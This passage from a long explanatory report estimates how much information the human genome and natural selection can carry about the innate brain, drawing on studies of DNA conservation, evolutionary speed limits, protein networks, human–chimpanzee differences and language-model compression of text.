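The exact wiring of a brain may matter less than Zador's list suggests. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a model of the fruit fly's visual system based only on its measured wiring. Researchers scrambled the connections while keeping the total length of wiring and the mix of long and short connections the same. The scrambled versions did consistently but only slightly worse on visual tasks. A few general facts about the wiring therefore seem to account for most of the performance on those tasks, and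 a genome could specify such facts in very few bits. Other behaviour, such as courtship, might depend more on exactly which neurons connect.

### DNA and its decoder

A more basic objection to the ceiling is that 0.75 GB is only the length of the DNA. DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, and a human embryo also needs a womb and a world with the right physics. If the cell, the womb and the physics contain a lot of information, the innate part of a person could be more complex than the genome.

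*The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to part of a variational autoencoder, an artificial neural network that learns to produce new examples of something, such as pictures of horses. One half of the network compresses the training pictures into a small set of numbers, and the other half expands such numbers into a new picture. In this comparison, evolution does the compressing, the genome holds the numbers, and the cells of the growing embryo expand them.

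Mitchell and Cheney argue that the genome is unlike a blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits. They use an image from the biologist Conrad Waddington, in which a developing cell is a ball rolling through valleys in a stretched canvas. Genes are pegs with ropes that pull on the canvas from below. Each rope affects several valleys, and each valley depends on several ropes.

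On this account, the genome only has to steer physical processes towards a viable animal, not describe the processes themselves. For example, it has to specify the sequence of amino acids in a protein, but not the physics that folds the protein into shape, how membranes stretch or how cells stick together.

Supporters of developmental systems theory go further and regard the genome as one inherited resource among many, alongside the cell, the environment and sometimes culture, none of which has special status. Mitchell and Cheney find this too vague to be very useful, though they accept that the genome and the fertilised egg could together be counted as the description of the organism.

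Counting the information in the egg need not add much to the total, because most of the egg's contents come from DNA too. Mitchell and Cheney note that the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins and the chemical marks on its chromosomes. As the embryo grows, it builds new machinery for reading the genome, because each new type of cell reads different parts of it. So the human genome includes instructions for most of the machinery that reads it, although a working cell is needed to start the process.

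The decoder also can contain little that is specific to humans, because other animals share most of it. A mouse embryo also develops in a womb, under the same physics and with similar cell machinery, so these shared features can't explain why one embryo becomes a mouse and the other a person. The difference must come from the DNA or from whatever is specific to human eggs, wombs and surroundings. Zador adds that there is no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks.

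In theory, a shared decoder could hold a complete plan for each species and need only one bit of DNA to choose between them. Something similar happens within ant species, where ants with the same genome can become workers, soldiers or queens depending on their environment. But the ant genome contains the information for all these forms because natural selection acted on all of them. There was no selection pressure for mouse cells to carry a plan for human psychology, so a decoder that contained one would be like the contrived computer with *War and Peace* built in.

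This reply covers only what distinguishes people from other animals. A reasoner who had never met any living thing would also need to know what people share with mice, such as hunger, pain and care for their young. Much of that information is also in the human genome, since the two species share many genes, but a reasoner with only the DNA sequence would still have to work out how cells use it.

### Growth as computation

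In an interview for TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger criticised AI researchers who say that 1 GB is far too little information to build a brain, so nearly everything must be learned. He said that 1 GB of genomic information can produce much more information through growth.

His examples include the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead one comes to life if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead in the next step. These rules take only a few lines to write down, yet with a suitable starting pattern the grid can carry out any computation. The technology company Cognizant describes a model closer to biology, in which a grid of cells with learned rules reproduces measurements of where nerve fibres run in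 the mouse brain.

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Hiesinger argues that the information in a brain has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy. Each step of growth activates genes whose products change which genes become active next. The genome therefore doesn't contain the final wiring, and the only way to get it is to run the process.

Whether growth produces information depends on what the word means. It does not increase Kolmogorov complexity by much. If a program *p* follows fixed rules for *t* steps and produces *x*, then

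*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*t*) + *c*,

where *c* is a small constant, because anyone can recover *x* by running *p* for *t* steps. Even a billion billion steps add only about 60 bits. In this sense, a grown brain is like the digits of pi. Hiesinger is right that a small genome can produce elaborate innate circuits, so the bottleneck is no argument that everything must be learned. But the number of bits needed to specify those circuits, given the decoder, is still no higher than the genome's capacity.

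His point matters more for someone trying to use the genome. A reasoner with the complete DNA sequence and perfect knowledge of cells would have all the information about the innate part of the brain, but might have to simulate an embryo's growth to learn anything from it. Observing people would probably be much easier, even if it took more data.

Growth adds bits when it involves chance. Hassan and Hiesinger (2015), in *Beyond Molecular Codes*, point out that two branches from one apple tree, grafted onto different roots, grow into trees with different branches. Neurons called Purkinje cells also branch differently from one another, even in genetically identical animals. A full description of one brain would have to include the results of these chance events, so it could be far longer than the genome.

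Most of those extra bits are noise if the goal is to understand people. In fruit flies, each neuron picks at random from thousands of versions of a surface protein called Dscam1, which helps its branches recognise and avoid one another. Any version works as long as neighbouring neurons are unlikely to have the same one, so the genome has to specify only the rule for choosing. Hassan and Hiesinger compare this to the random codes of garage door openers.

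Simple rules of this kind can give precise results. Hassan and Hiesinger describe a model of the fly's visual system in which three rules explain how about 5,000 growing nerve fibres connect to the right partners at the same time, almost without error. They also cite a child born without the right half of the brain. The left half developed maps of both sides of the visual field, and the child had nearly normal vision. If each fibre had followed a fixed address, half of them would have been directed to the missing half of the brain.

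*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version of the genomic bottleneck in which the genome encodes a range of probable values for each weight, and the weights of each new network are drawn at random from those ranges.

### What a regular environment supplies

Besides chance, an animal's surroundings can add information that the genome lacks. If those surroundings are the same for every member of a species, the result may look innate. Adult monkeys have brain areas that respond mainly to faces, in much the same places in each animal. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that researchers raised macaques for a year without letting them see a face. The carers wore masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys. Brain scans then showed no face areas, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in their usual places. After the monkeys began seeing faces, their face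 areas never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

This fits with the coarse preference for faces that monkeys show without experience. A newborn that tends to look at faces will see many of them, and ordinary learning could supply much of the detail. The genome would then need enough bits to specify the preference and a brain that can learn from what it sees, but not a detailed model of a face.

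The genome therefore limits what is innate, but not everything that people have in common. Children in every society encounter faces, speech and gravity and learn about them. Some of what they learn comes indirectly from DNA, since other people's genomes shaped the faces a child sees. But no genome encodes how objects fall or which foods grow nearby, and an outsider would have to learn this from the world.

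## How much of the genome carries selected information

The human genome can hold 0.75 GB, but that figure counts every letter of DNA, whether or not it does anything. The functional genome, the part whose sequence matters to the organism, is much smaller. Researchers comparing species have estimated it at roughly 55 to 85 MB. Others have tried to calculate how much information natural selection can maintain, or how much it would take to describe the body's chemistry. Their estimates are lower, from 25 MB down to a fraction of a megabyte, but are based on weaker arguments. All these figures cover the whole body, including the liver and the immune system, so the part that concerns the brain must be smaller still.

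### The dispute over ENCODE

In 2012 the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), a large project to map the activity of human DNA, assigned a "biochemical function" to 80% of the genome, which would be 600 MB at 2 bits per letter. The project counted a stretch of DNA as functional if at least one of its tests detected activity there, for example if cells copied it into RNA. According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, news reports that ENCODE had refuted the existence of large amounts of useless DNA got a lot of attention, and critics soon objected that ENCODE's definition of function was extremely loose.

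Their main objection was that DNA can be active without doing anything for the organism. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares ENCODE's reasoning to concluding, after a car hits a pedestrian, that the hood's function is to harm pedestrians. *Genomic indicators of gene function* lists sources of activity that may serve no purpose, including random noise in cells, sloppy copying of DNA into RNA, and errors in the experiments. The 80% figure also depends on which tests the researchers ran and how strong a signal they required.

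Most critics prefer to ask whether natural selection preserves a sequence. If changing a letter harms the organism, individuals with the change leave fewer descendants, so the original letter tends to survive. If the letter doesn't matter, changes accumulate at the mutation rate.

### What selection preserves

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared the DNA of pairs of mammals, looking for stretches where no letters had been inserted or deleted. In DNA that isn't under selection, insertions and deletions fall more or less at random, so the distances between them follow a predictable pattern. The researchers found many more long, undisturbed stretches than this pattern predicts and attributed the excess to selection.

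The amount of preserved DNA that Rands and colleagues found depended on which species they compared. Humans and mice share about 69 million letters of it, or 2.2% of the human genome, while humans and horses share about 111 million. They concluded that functional DNA changes over time, as some sequences lose their function and others gain one. They estimated that half of the functional DNA outside protein-coding genes has turned over in about the last 130 million years. For DNA that encodes proteins, the same turnover would take over a billion years.

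A comparison with mice misses any function that arose after the human and mouse lineages split. Rands and colleagues extrapolated to the present and estimated that selection now preserves 8.2% of the human genome (range 7.1% to 9.2%). The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA has stayed constant, which they acknowledge they could not formally justify.

For the Zoonomia project, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species. They measured how much less each letter had changed than letters in old repeated sequences that appear to have no function, and estimated that selection has preserved at least 332 million letters, or 10.7% of the human genome. They could identify 101 million of these letters individually. Of these 101 million, 80% lay outside the parts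 of genes that encode proteins, and half had no functional label in ENCODE's database.

| Measure | Share of the genome | Letters | Size at 2 bits per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemical activity (ENCODE) | 80% | 2.4 billion | 600 MB |
| Preserved across mammals, lower bound (Zoonomia) | 10.7% | 332 million | 83 MB |
| Preserved in humans today, from insertions and deletions | 8.2% | 220 to 286 million | 55 to 72 MB |
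| Preserved letters identified one by one (Zoonomia) | 3.3% | 101 million | 25 MB |
| Preserved in both humans and mice | 2.2% | 69 million | 17 MB |

Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, notes that the Zoonomia estimate is about a third higher than the 253 million letters at the centre of the earlier range, and that the project's methods did not account for known differences in mutation rate between parts of the genome. Christmas and colleagues also got different totals for different species, from 239 million letters in the mouse to 359 million in the chimpanzee, and could not tell whether the differences were real. Given these uncertainties, the two estimates agree fairly well.

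Ponting also cites a result that bears directly on ENCODE's definition. The Zoonomia researchers examined 15.6 million places where proteins that can switch genes on or off attach to DNA, and found no sign that selection had preserved the sequence in 88% of them. Ponting thinks this indicates that the proteins' attachment rarely affects gene activity.

Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, argue that using conservation to test for function is circular. Researchers estimate how fast useless DNA changes from sequences left behind by transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome), which assumes that those sequences are useless. They add that sequences that regulate genes can change more freely than sequences that encode proteins, so a lack of conservation does not prove a lack of function.

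The charge of circularity applies better to Zoonomia's method than to that of Rands and colleagues. They worked out the pattern expected in useless DNA from the spacing of insertions and deletions, then found that virtually all the old transposon sequences fit it. The point about regulatory DNA is a good one and is the reason for extrapolating to the present. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* supports the extrapolation with evidence that regulatory sequences conserved only among primates are still under selection in people. But even doubling the Zoonomia estimate would put the functional genome at about 166 MB, far below 600 MB.

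### Why a preserved letter may hold less than 2 bits

Counting 2 bits for each preserved letter assumes that only one of the four letters would work in that position, but often several would. DNA encodes proteins in groups of three letters, and the 64 possible groups specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. A group can therefore convey at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits, of its 6-bit capacity. Consistent with this, Christmas and colleagues found that selection had detectably preserved 74% of the letters in genes that cannot change without altering the protein, but only 18.5% of those where any of the four letters gives the same protein.

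Selection can also preserve a letter that matters only because of the letters around it. Many different sequences might make an equally good protein, but once one of them has evolved, changing a single letter may still break it. The number of preserved letters then exceeds the number of bits needed to specify a protein that works.

DNA that looks unpreserved may also carry some information. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that selection may favour particular letters too weakly to detect, and that many slight preferences could add up to considerable information. So 55 to 85 MB is the size of the DNA that selection visibly preserves, not a strict upper or lower limit on the selected information in the genome.

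### Yudkowsky's bound of 25 MB

In principle, one could also calculate the most information that selection can protect from copying errors. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky attempted this in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007).

Yudkowsky started with the strength of selection. If each pair of parents has 16 children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has picked one child in eight, which corresponds to 3 bits. For mammals, he assumed about 1 bit per generation, as if half the children survived. All the genes under selection in the whole population have to share this one bit.

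Mammals miscopy about one letter in 100 million (10⁸) each generation. For a genome to stay intact, selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as they appear. Yudkowsky argued that removing each one takes one death on average, whether the letter it changes is vital or of minor importance. A mutation that kills every carrier disappears with the first, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 individuals before it kills anyone, but still causes one death on average.

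A genome with 10⁸ letters that matter gains about one harmful mutation each time it is copied. If half the children die, there is roughly one death for each survivor, which is just enough to remove the new mutations. With more letters than that, errors would build up faster than selection could remove them. At 2 bits each, 10⁸ letters hold 25 MB.

The result seemed to fit what geneticists knew. The Human Genome Project had found about 25,000 protein-coding genes. If each protein has 300 amino acids, these genes take up only 22.5 million letters, which leaves plenty of room for regulatory DNA.

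The bound applies to the number of letters that have to stay intact, which may be larger than their Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky gave the example of a gene that evolution copies and then modifies. Given the first gene, the second takes few bits to describe, but mutations can damage any of its letters.

### How the bound failed

Yudkowsky tested the argument with a short simulation, which did not give the expected result. Each pair of parents had four children, who inherited a random mixture of their parents' genes, and the fitter half of the population survived. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information the population could maintain was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, that is on the order of 10¹⁶ letters, over a million times the length of the human genome. Yudkowsky added a warning to his post, advising readers not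 to cite the calculation.

A summary of the discussion on the forum LessWrong explains the error. Each mutation may cause one death on average, but a single death can remove many mutations. If individuals carry an average of *N* harmful mutations and mate at random, the number typically varies by about √*N* between individuals, or 10 when *N* is 100. If the half of the population with more mutations dies, the survivors average about 92 mutations and the dead about 108. Selection has lowered the average by 8, so it can keep up with eight new mutations per individual each generation instead of one.

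If all 3 billion letters mattered, each copy of the genome would gain about 30 harmful mutations per generation. By this report's calculation, selection could remove 30 per generation once each individual carried about 1,400, provided that the half of the population with the most harmful mutations died every generation, with no luck involved. Real selection is much less exact. The calculation shows that the argument for 25 MB fails, but it does not show that all human DNA is functional.

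The direct measurements also count against the bound, since the low end of Rands and colleagues' range is more than twice 25 MB. Christmas and colleagues identified 101 million letters one by one, which was as many as they could detect with 240 species and a strict threshold. That total happens to match Yudkowsky's figure almost exactly. With a looser threshold they got 7.6% of the genome, or about 59 MB.

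### Worden and MacKay on the speed of evolution

In 1995, Robert Worden of University College London derived a limit on how much information a species can gain per generation, which he defended in a later postscript, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). He measures information in the bodies and behaviour of a species, not in its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and many generations later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. It also gains one bit if the spread of its members' weights shrinks by half. According to Worden, a species in which each pair has *n* offspring can gain at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation over the long run, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen.

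In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different conclusion using a model in which a genome consists of *G* bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. The population gains about one bit per generation if variation comes only from mutation, but on the order of √*G* bits if it comes from sex, which mixes the genes of two parents.

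The reason is the same as in Yudkowsky's failed simulation. In a random population with *G* = 10⁸, individuals average 50 million good bits, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Removing the worse half raises the average by about 4,000. Sex then reshuffles the survivors' genes, which restores most of the variation, so the next round of selection can raise the average again. Without sex, the population soon consists of near-copies of its best members, and further improvement depends on new mutations.

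Worden rejects this result because he considers MacKay's assumption about fitness absurd. A cell makes energy through a chain of chemical reactions, each needing its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the others can't make up for it. Fitness is then more like a product than a sum, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Worden also objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting, since nobody can look at a genome and tell the good bits from the bad.

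He uses the example of a new sense organ to illustrate how slow evolution must be. The organ takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. A population is very unlikely to get all 40 bits right by chance, so he divides them into ten stages of 4 bits, each of which raises fitness by 2%. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right combination. With a 2% advantage, this group needs about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the species gains 0.03 bits per generation.

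Worden concedes that others might find flaws in this example. A large one is that it follows a single trait, while a sexual population can improve many traits at once, because children can inherit one improvement from each parent. If 100 unrelated traits were spreading at this rate, the population would gain 3 bits per generation. Selection would have to be strong enough to favour them all at once, and the strength required depends on how the effects of different genes combine.

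### The newer theory of Hledík, Barton and Tkačik

Hledík and colleagues addressed the problem of definition by comparing evolution with and without selection. Their measure is

*D* = Σ *ψ*(*u*) log₂(*ψ*(*u*)/*φ*(*u*)),

where *ψ*(*u*) is the probability that evolution produces the outcome *u* with selection, and *φ*(*u*) is the probability without it. If selection guarantees one particular letter where all four would otherwise be equally likely, that letter contributes 2 bits. If it only makes one letter somewhat more likely than the rest, the contribution is a fraction of a bit. The outcomes can be gene frequencies in a population, DNA sequences or physical traits. The information in the traits can never exceed the information in the DNA, which in turn can't exceed the information in the gene frequencies.

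They proved that the information a population gains in one generation is at most

*kNC*,

where *N* is the number of individuals, *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents, and *C* measures how much fitness varies within the population. The early limits had allowed about *C* bits, so the new bound is higher by a factor of roughly *N*.

Populations approach the higher bound only when selection on each gene is weak. If selection is so strong that only the carriers of one variant can reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation. Most of that selection only speeds up the variant's spread, without adding to the information the population ends up with. Under weak selection, chance causes much of the change in how common a variant is, and selection only makes the better outcome somewhat more likely. The earlier theories set limits that were too strict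 because they left out chance.

A simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each shows how the information maintained by weak selection adds up across genes. Every gene had a good and a bad variant. Selection was so weak that it maintained only 0.088 bits per gene, equivalent to raising the chance of finding the good variant from 50% to about 67%. Together the genes held 88 bits. By this report's calculation, the rule for strong selection would have allowed fewer than 2 bits for the same variation in fitness.

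In this simulation, each good variant multiplied fitness by a fixed factor, so Worden's point that fitness is more like a product than a sum is not enough to support his limit. His stronger claim, that the parts of a complex organ are useless unless they all work together, could still support it. Hledík and colleagues accept that such interactions can make information harder to maintain. But they note that studies of human genomes commonly find traits influenced by many genes with small effects, and their theory fits those traits well. The evolution of a new organ may be closer to Worden's description.

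Hledík and colleagues calculated that a population of 10,000 could in theory gain 600 million bits, or 75 MB, in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains. They could not find a general limit on how much information a population can maintain. For typical populations, their formula for weak selection gives a figure far larger than the genome, so something else must set the limit. Population genetics therefore provides no reliable limit below the genome's own capacity, and the comparisons between species are the better guide.

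### How much brain design evolution could have produced

Worden also uses his limit to estimate the complexity of animal brains. Brains have been evolving for over 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, the total would be 10 million bits, or 1.25 MB. He treats this as a rough upper limit on the information in the design of any animal's brain. Since the human brain grew rapidly only in the last 2 million years, he concludes that people share about 99% of their brain design with other primates.

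He equates 2 million years with 10,000 generations, but that would make each generation 200 years long. At 20 years per generation, there were 100,000 generations. A tenth of a bit per generation would then provide 10,000 bits (about 1 KB) of new brain design, and one bit per generation would provide 100,000 bits (about 12 KB). These figures depend on a limit that Hledík and colleagues have shown can be exceeded. Still, the human brain had far less time to change than earlier brains had to evolve, so most of its design is probably much older than the human species.

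Worden used the same reasoning against a theory of language proposed by Chomsky and others. On their account, people acquired the ability to combine words into larger and larger units in a single, rapid event less than 200,000 years ago. Worden supposes that the change required 24 bits of new design. In a population of about 2¹³ people, the probability that someone would have that design by chance is 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹¹, or about one in 2,000. He says that events with a probability below one in a billion can safely be dismissed, but this probability is far above that. If every generation had the same chance, we would expect the event about once in 2,000 generations, or some 40,000 years. His argument works only if the ability takes considerably more than 24 bits.

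### Smith's protein network

Warren Smith, whose criticisms of Landauer's memory experiments are described above, tried to avoid counting DNA. DNA affects the body mainly through proteins and other molecules, which speed up or slow down one another's production. Smith reasoned that a description of this chemical network would be enough to predict how a body and brain develop, and might be much shorter than the DNA.

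He assumed that human cells contain about 23,000 kinds of protein and 10,000 other important chemicals, so that the network has *D* = 33,000 members. If two others typically influence each member, there are *D*(*D* − 1)/2 possible pairs to choose from, and describing the connections takes

*D* log₂(*D*(*D* − 1)/2) bits.

He added 48 bits per chemical for the strengths of its interactions and 5 bits for its starting concentration. The total was 2.4 million bits, or 0.3 MB. In a second version, he also counted the separate pieces into which cells cut the RNA copies of genes, in case these pieces help regulate other genes. That raised *D* to 414,800 and the total to 32.4 million bits, or about 4 MB.

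Both totals contain a mistake in the figures for the connections, which Smith gives as 0.66 million bits in the first version and 10.4 million in the second. By this report's check, these figures match the formula only with natural logarithms, but a count of bits requires base 2. The correct figures are 0.96 million and 15.1 million, which raise the totals to about 2.7 million and 37 million bits. The difference is small compared with Smith's own margin of error, which is a factor of three in either direction.

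A more serious weakness is that the network describes only concentrations. A growing brain also depends on where molecules are, how cells stick together and how tissues fold. A decoder that already contained the relevant physics could supply some of this, but it would still need information about which proteins make cells sticky and how strongly. Smith's assumption that two chemicals typically influence each of the others is also a guess, based on a rough look at charts of known reactions.

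### Baum's estimate from random proteins

Smith found support in a calculation by Eric Baum, which he repeated with updated numbers. Specifying a protein of 300 amino acids takes 300 × log₂ 20, or 1,297 bits. The total for 23,341 genes is 30 million bits, and doubling this to allow for regulation gives 60 million bits, or 7.5 MB.

Baum then noted that many different sequences can do the same job. In an experiment by Keefe and Szostak, about one in 10¹¹ random chains of 80 amino acids could attach to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. If someone had a long list of random chains, a number of about 37 bits would be enough to point to one that worked. At 37 bits per protein, doubled for regulation, the human total falls to 1.7 million bits, or 0.2 MB. (Baum's own result was over four times larger because of an arithmetic error, according to Smith.)

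This extrapolates from a single, fairly simple task to every protein in the body. An enzyme that must carry out a precise reaction, at the right speed and without interfering with thousands of others, may be much rarer among random chains. Still, Baum's approach shows how far the number of preserved letters could exceed the bits needed. Writing out 80 amino acids takes 346 bits, more than nine times the 37 needed to find a chain that works.

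Smith was encouraged that 1.7 million bits is close to his own 2.4 million. But both calculations multiply a number of molecules by a rough guess at the bits each one needs. Both guesses come to about 73 bits, and they could easily agree by chance.

### From the whole body to human intelligence

Smith's smallest figures are for human intelligence alone. He assumed that human and chimpanzee genomes are 98% the same and that the network differs by the same 2%, so he divided his totals by 50. That gives 6 KB or 81 KB for what distinguishes a human brain from that of "some unintelligent animal". With the corrected logarithms, the figures are about 7 and 93 KB.

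The 2% difference between the sequences doesn't justify dividing by 50, because it could affect much more or much less than 2% of the network. Smith himself cites the finding that only 29% of genes encode exactly the same protein in both species. If each of the other 71% had slightly different effects in the network, the difference could be as much as 1.9 million bits, or 0.24 MB. Many of these changes probably have no effect. On the other hand, in the deer mice described earlier, changes at a few places in the genome were enough to produce a new kind of burrow.

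The figures also cover only what separates people from chimpanzees. They are estimates of conditional complexity, given a complete account of an ape.

### Human and chimpanzee DNA

Another estimate comes from comparing the genomes directly. According to the chimpanzee genome study that Smith cites, humans and chimpanzees differ by 35 million single-letter changes and 5 million insertions and deletions. If the changes are listed in order, each single-letter change takes about 8 bits for its position and another 1.6 for the new letter. At Smith's round figure of 10 bits per change, the full list of 40 million changes takes 400 million bits, or 50 MB.

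Most of those changes are in DNA that appears to do nothing. Smith assumed that 2% of the genome is functional, which leaves 8 million bits, or 1 MB. About half of the changes occurred in the ancestors of chimpanzees, so the human share is 0.5 MB. With the later estimate that 8.2% is functional, the human share would be about 2 MB. That is probably too high, because selection removes changes from functional DNA more often than from the rest, and some of the remaining changes have no effect.

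Geneticists have tried to find the changes that matter by looking for human accelerated regions, short stretches of DNA that stayed almost the same in other mammals for tens of millions of years and then changed quickly in human ancestors. They have catalogued a few thousand, most of them outside protein-coding genes. If 3,000 regions had five important changes each, listing all 15,000 would take about 300,000 bits, or 40 KB. That falls between Smith's two figures, but five changes per region is only an assumption, and other kinds of change may also matter.

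Researchers can easily misjudge which genetic changes made humans different. Unlike other great apes, humans lack a working copy of the gene *CMAH*, and researchers once speculated that its loss explained the growth of the human brain. Christmas and colleagues found that the gene is also inactive in 40 of the 239 species they examined, including several rodents and bats. Ponting concludes from the Zoonomia results that we can learn little about a species' distinctive traits from its genome alone.

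### Differences between people

Christmas and colleagues also report how common the rarer variant is at 622 million places where human genomes vary. Most of these variants are very rare. Multiplying their average frequencies by the number of places implies that one copy of a person's genome contains about 2.5 million of the rarer variants. By this report's calculation, a list of them would take about 4 MB, or 3 MB for someone who already had the catalogue of places. Two people's genomes therefore differ by a few megabytes.

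Only about 54,000 of the 2.5 million variants are at letters that Christmas and colleagues individually identified as preserved by selection, and listing them takes about 0.1 MB. Variants elsewhere can also influence traits, especially where each has a small effect, so the inherited differences between people may take more than 0.1 MB to describe. But 0.1 MB is tiny compared with the 55 to 85 MB of preserved DNA that people largely share. A reasoner who had worked out what one person's genome contributes to the mind would already know most of what anyone else's genome contributes.

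## What language models show about the size of language and written knowledge

The estimates of what people learn all depend on assumptions about how they store it. Language models, neural networks that learn to predict what comes next in a text, provide a check without those assumptions. If a model with *P* parameters can do a task, and each parameter takes *b* bits to store, then *P* × *b* bits are enough for that task, given a decoder that can run the network. This is only an upper bound, because the task may need far fewer bits.

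Language models predict text, so they can also be used to measure how much information it contains. People were the first good predictors of English. A predictor that gives the next character a probability of *p* can encode it in log₂(1/*p*) bits, so better predictions make a shorter file.

### Guessing and betting on English

In 1951, Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* treated English as a sequence of 27 symbols, the 26 letters and the space. If all 27 were equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits. Allowing for how common each symbol is lowers this to 4.03 bits, and allowing for common pairs and triples lowers it to 3.32 and 3.1. To capture longer patterns, Shannon had someone guess a text one letter at a time, trying again after each mistake. When the guesser knew about 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

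The number of guesses for each letter is enough to rebuild the text, provided the recipient has an identical guesser. If *q*ᵢ is the share of letters that took *i* guesses, the entropy per letter, *H*, lies between two bounds:

Σ *i*(*q*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ₊₁) log₂ *i* ≤ *H* ≤ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(1/*q*ᵢ).

The upper bound is the entropy of the number of guesses needed for each letter. The lower bound is the least entropy a text could have if an ideal guesser needed those numbers of guesses. With the previous 100 letters known, the lower bound was 0.6 bits per letter and the upper bound was 1.3.

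In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked participants to bet on the next character in a text instead of guessing it. Participants divided their money among all 27 symbols, and the share placed on the correct symbol was taken as its probability. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) reports that bets by 12 people on the book Shannon had used gave entropy estimates between 1.29 and 1.90 bits per character. Two people who bet on longer passages from another book produced estimates of 1.26 and 1.30.

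Ren and colleagues repeated Shannon's guessing game online, with 683 people and 172,954 predicted characters. The lowest upper bound on entropy they measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, after about 70 characters of context. Extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22 bits. They found that a reliable estimate may need about 1,000 predictions at each position in the text. Shannon used 100 per position, all made by his wife, according to earlier accounts.

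### How far language models compress text

In the 1990s, Kontoyiannis asked why people were so much better than machines at this task, but machines have since overtaken them. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 models on text published shortly before the test, to reduce the chance that it was in their training data. The best of the larger models, Gemma-4-31B, could compress English encyclopedia articles to 6.98% of their original size. Since a byte is 8 bits and nearly always holds one English character, that is about 0.56 bits per character. The same model needed 0.60 bits per byte for news, 0.73 for fiction and 0.25 for C++ code.

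The comparison with people is not exact, because the models had to predict capital letters and punctuation, which Shannon left out, but could also use much more of the preceding text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that four models were within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of preceding text, and that the number of bits per character kept falling slowly as this increased to about 10,000. The decline showed no sign of levelling off for general web text, though it seemed to for poetry.

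English therefore may not have a single entropy per character. The later pages of a book add less information than the first, because the reader has learned the subject, the names and the author's habits. One bit per character remains a good round figure for ordinary passages. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model's average of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token, which is a word or part of a word.

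### Counting the model as well as the text

These rates don't count the model itself, which the recipient needs to decode the file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) gives both a raw rate and an adjusted rate that includes the parameters. For an ordinary compressor the two are almost the same, since the program is a few kilobytes at most. A large language model's adjusted rate is very poor when it compresses only 1 GB of data.

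English Wikipedia shows how large the difference can be. It had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, which is 27 GB of plain text at six characters per word, including spaces and punctuation. The table uses the rates Tan and colleagues measured on new encyclopedia articles and counts each parameter as 16 bits.

| | Falcon-H1-0.5B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.5 billion | 31.3 billion |
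| Bits per byte of encyclopedia text | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Compressed text | 2.8 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Model | 1.0 GB | 62.6 GB |
| Total | 3.8 GB | 64.5 GB |

With Gemma, the total is more than twice the size of the original text. Its extra parameters would save as much space as they take up only if there were about 1.7 TB of similar text to compress.

The raw rate applies only to a recipient who already has all the knowledge stored in the model. For anyone else, the smaller model's total of 3.8 GB is a better guide to the combined size of the text and that knowledge.

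### Bits per parameter

A parameter usually takes up 16 bits on disk, but a network may use much less of that space. To find out how much it uses, researchers train networks on data whose information content they know exactly.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. There were 200 possible birthplaces, for example, so each one carried 7.6 bits. Each person's details came to about 48 bits, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li turned these details into short biographies, trained models of different sizes on them, and calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy.

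The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful passages, much as a web address would, raised that to half.

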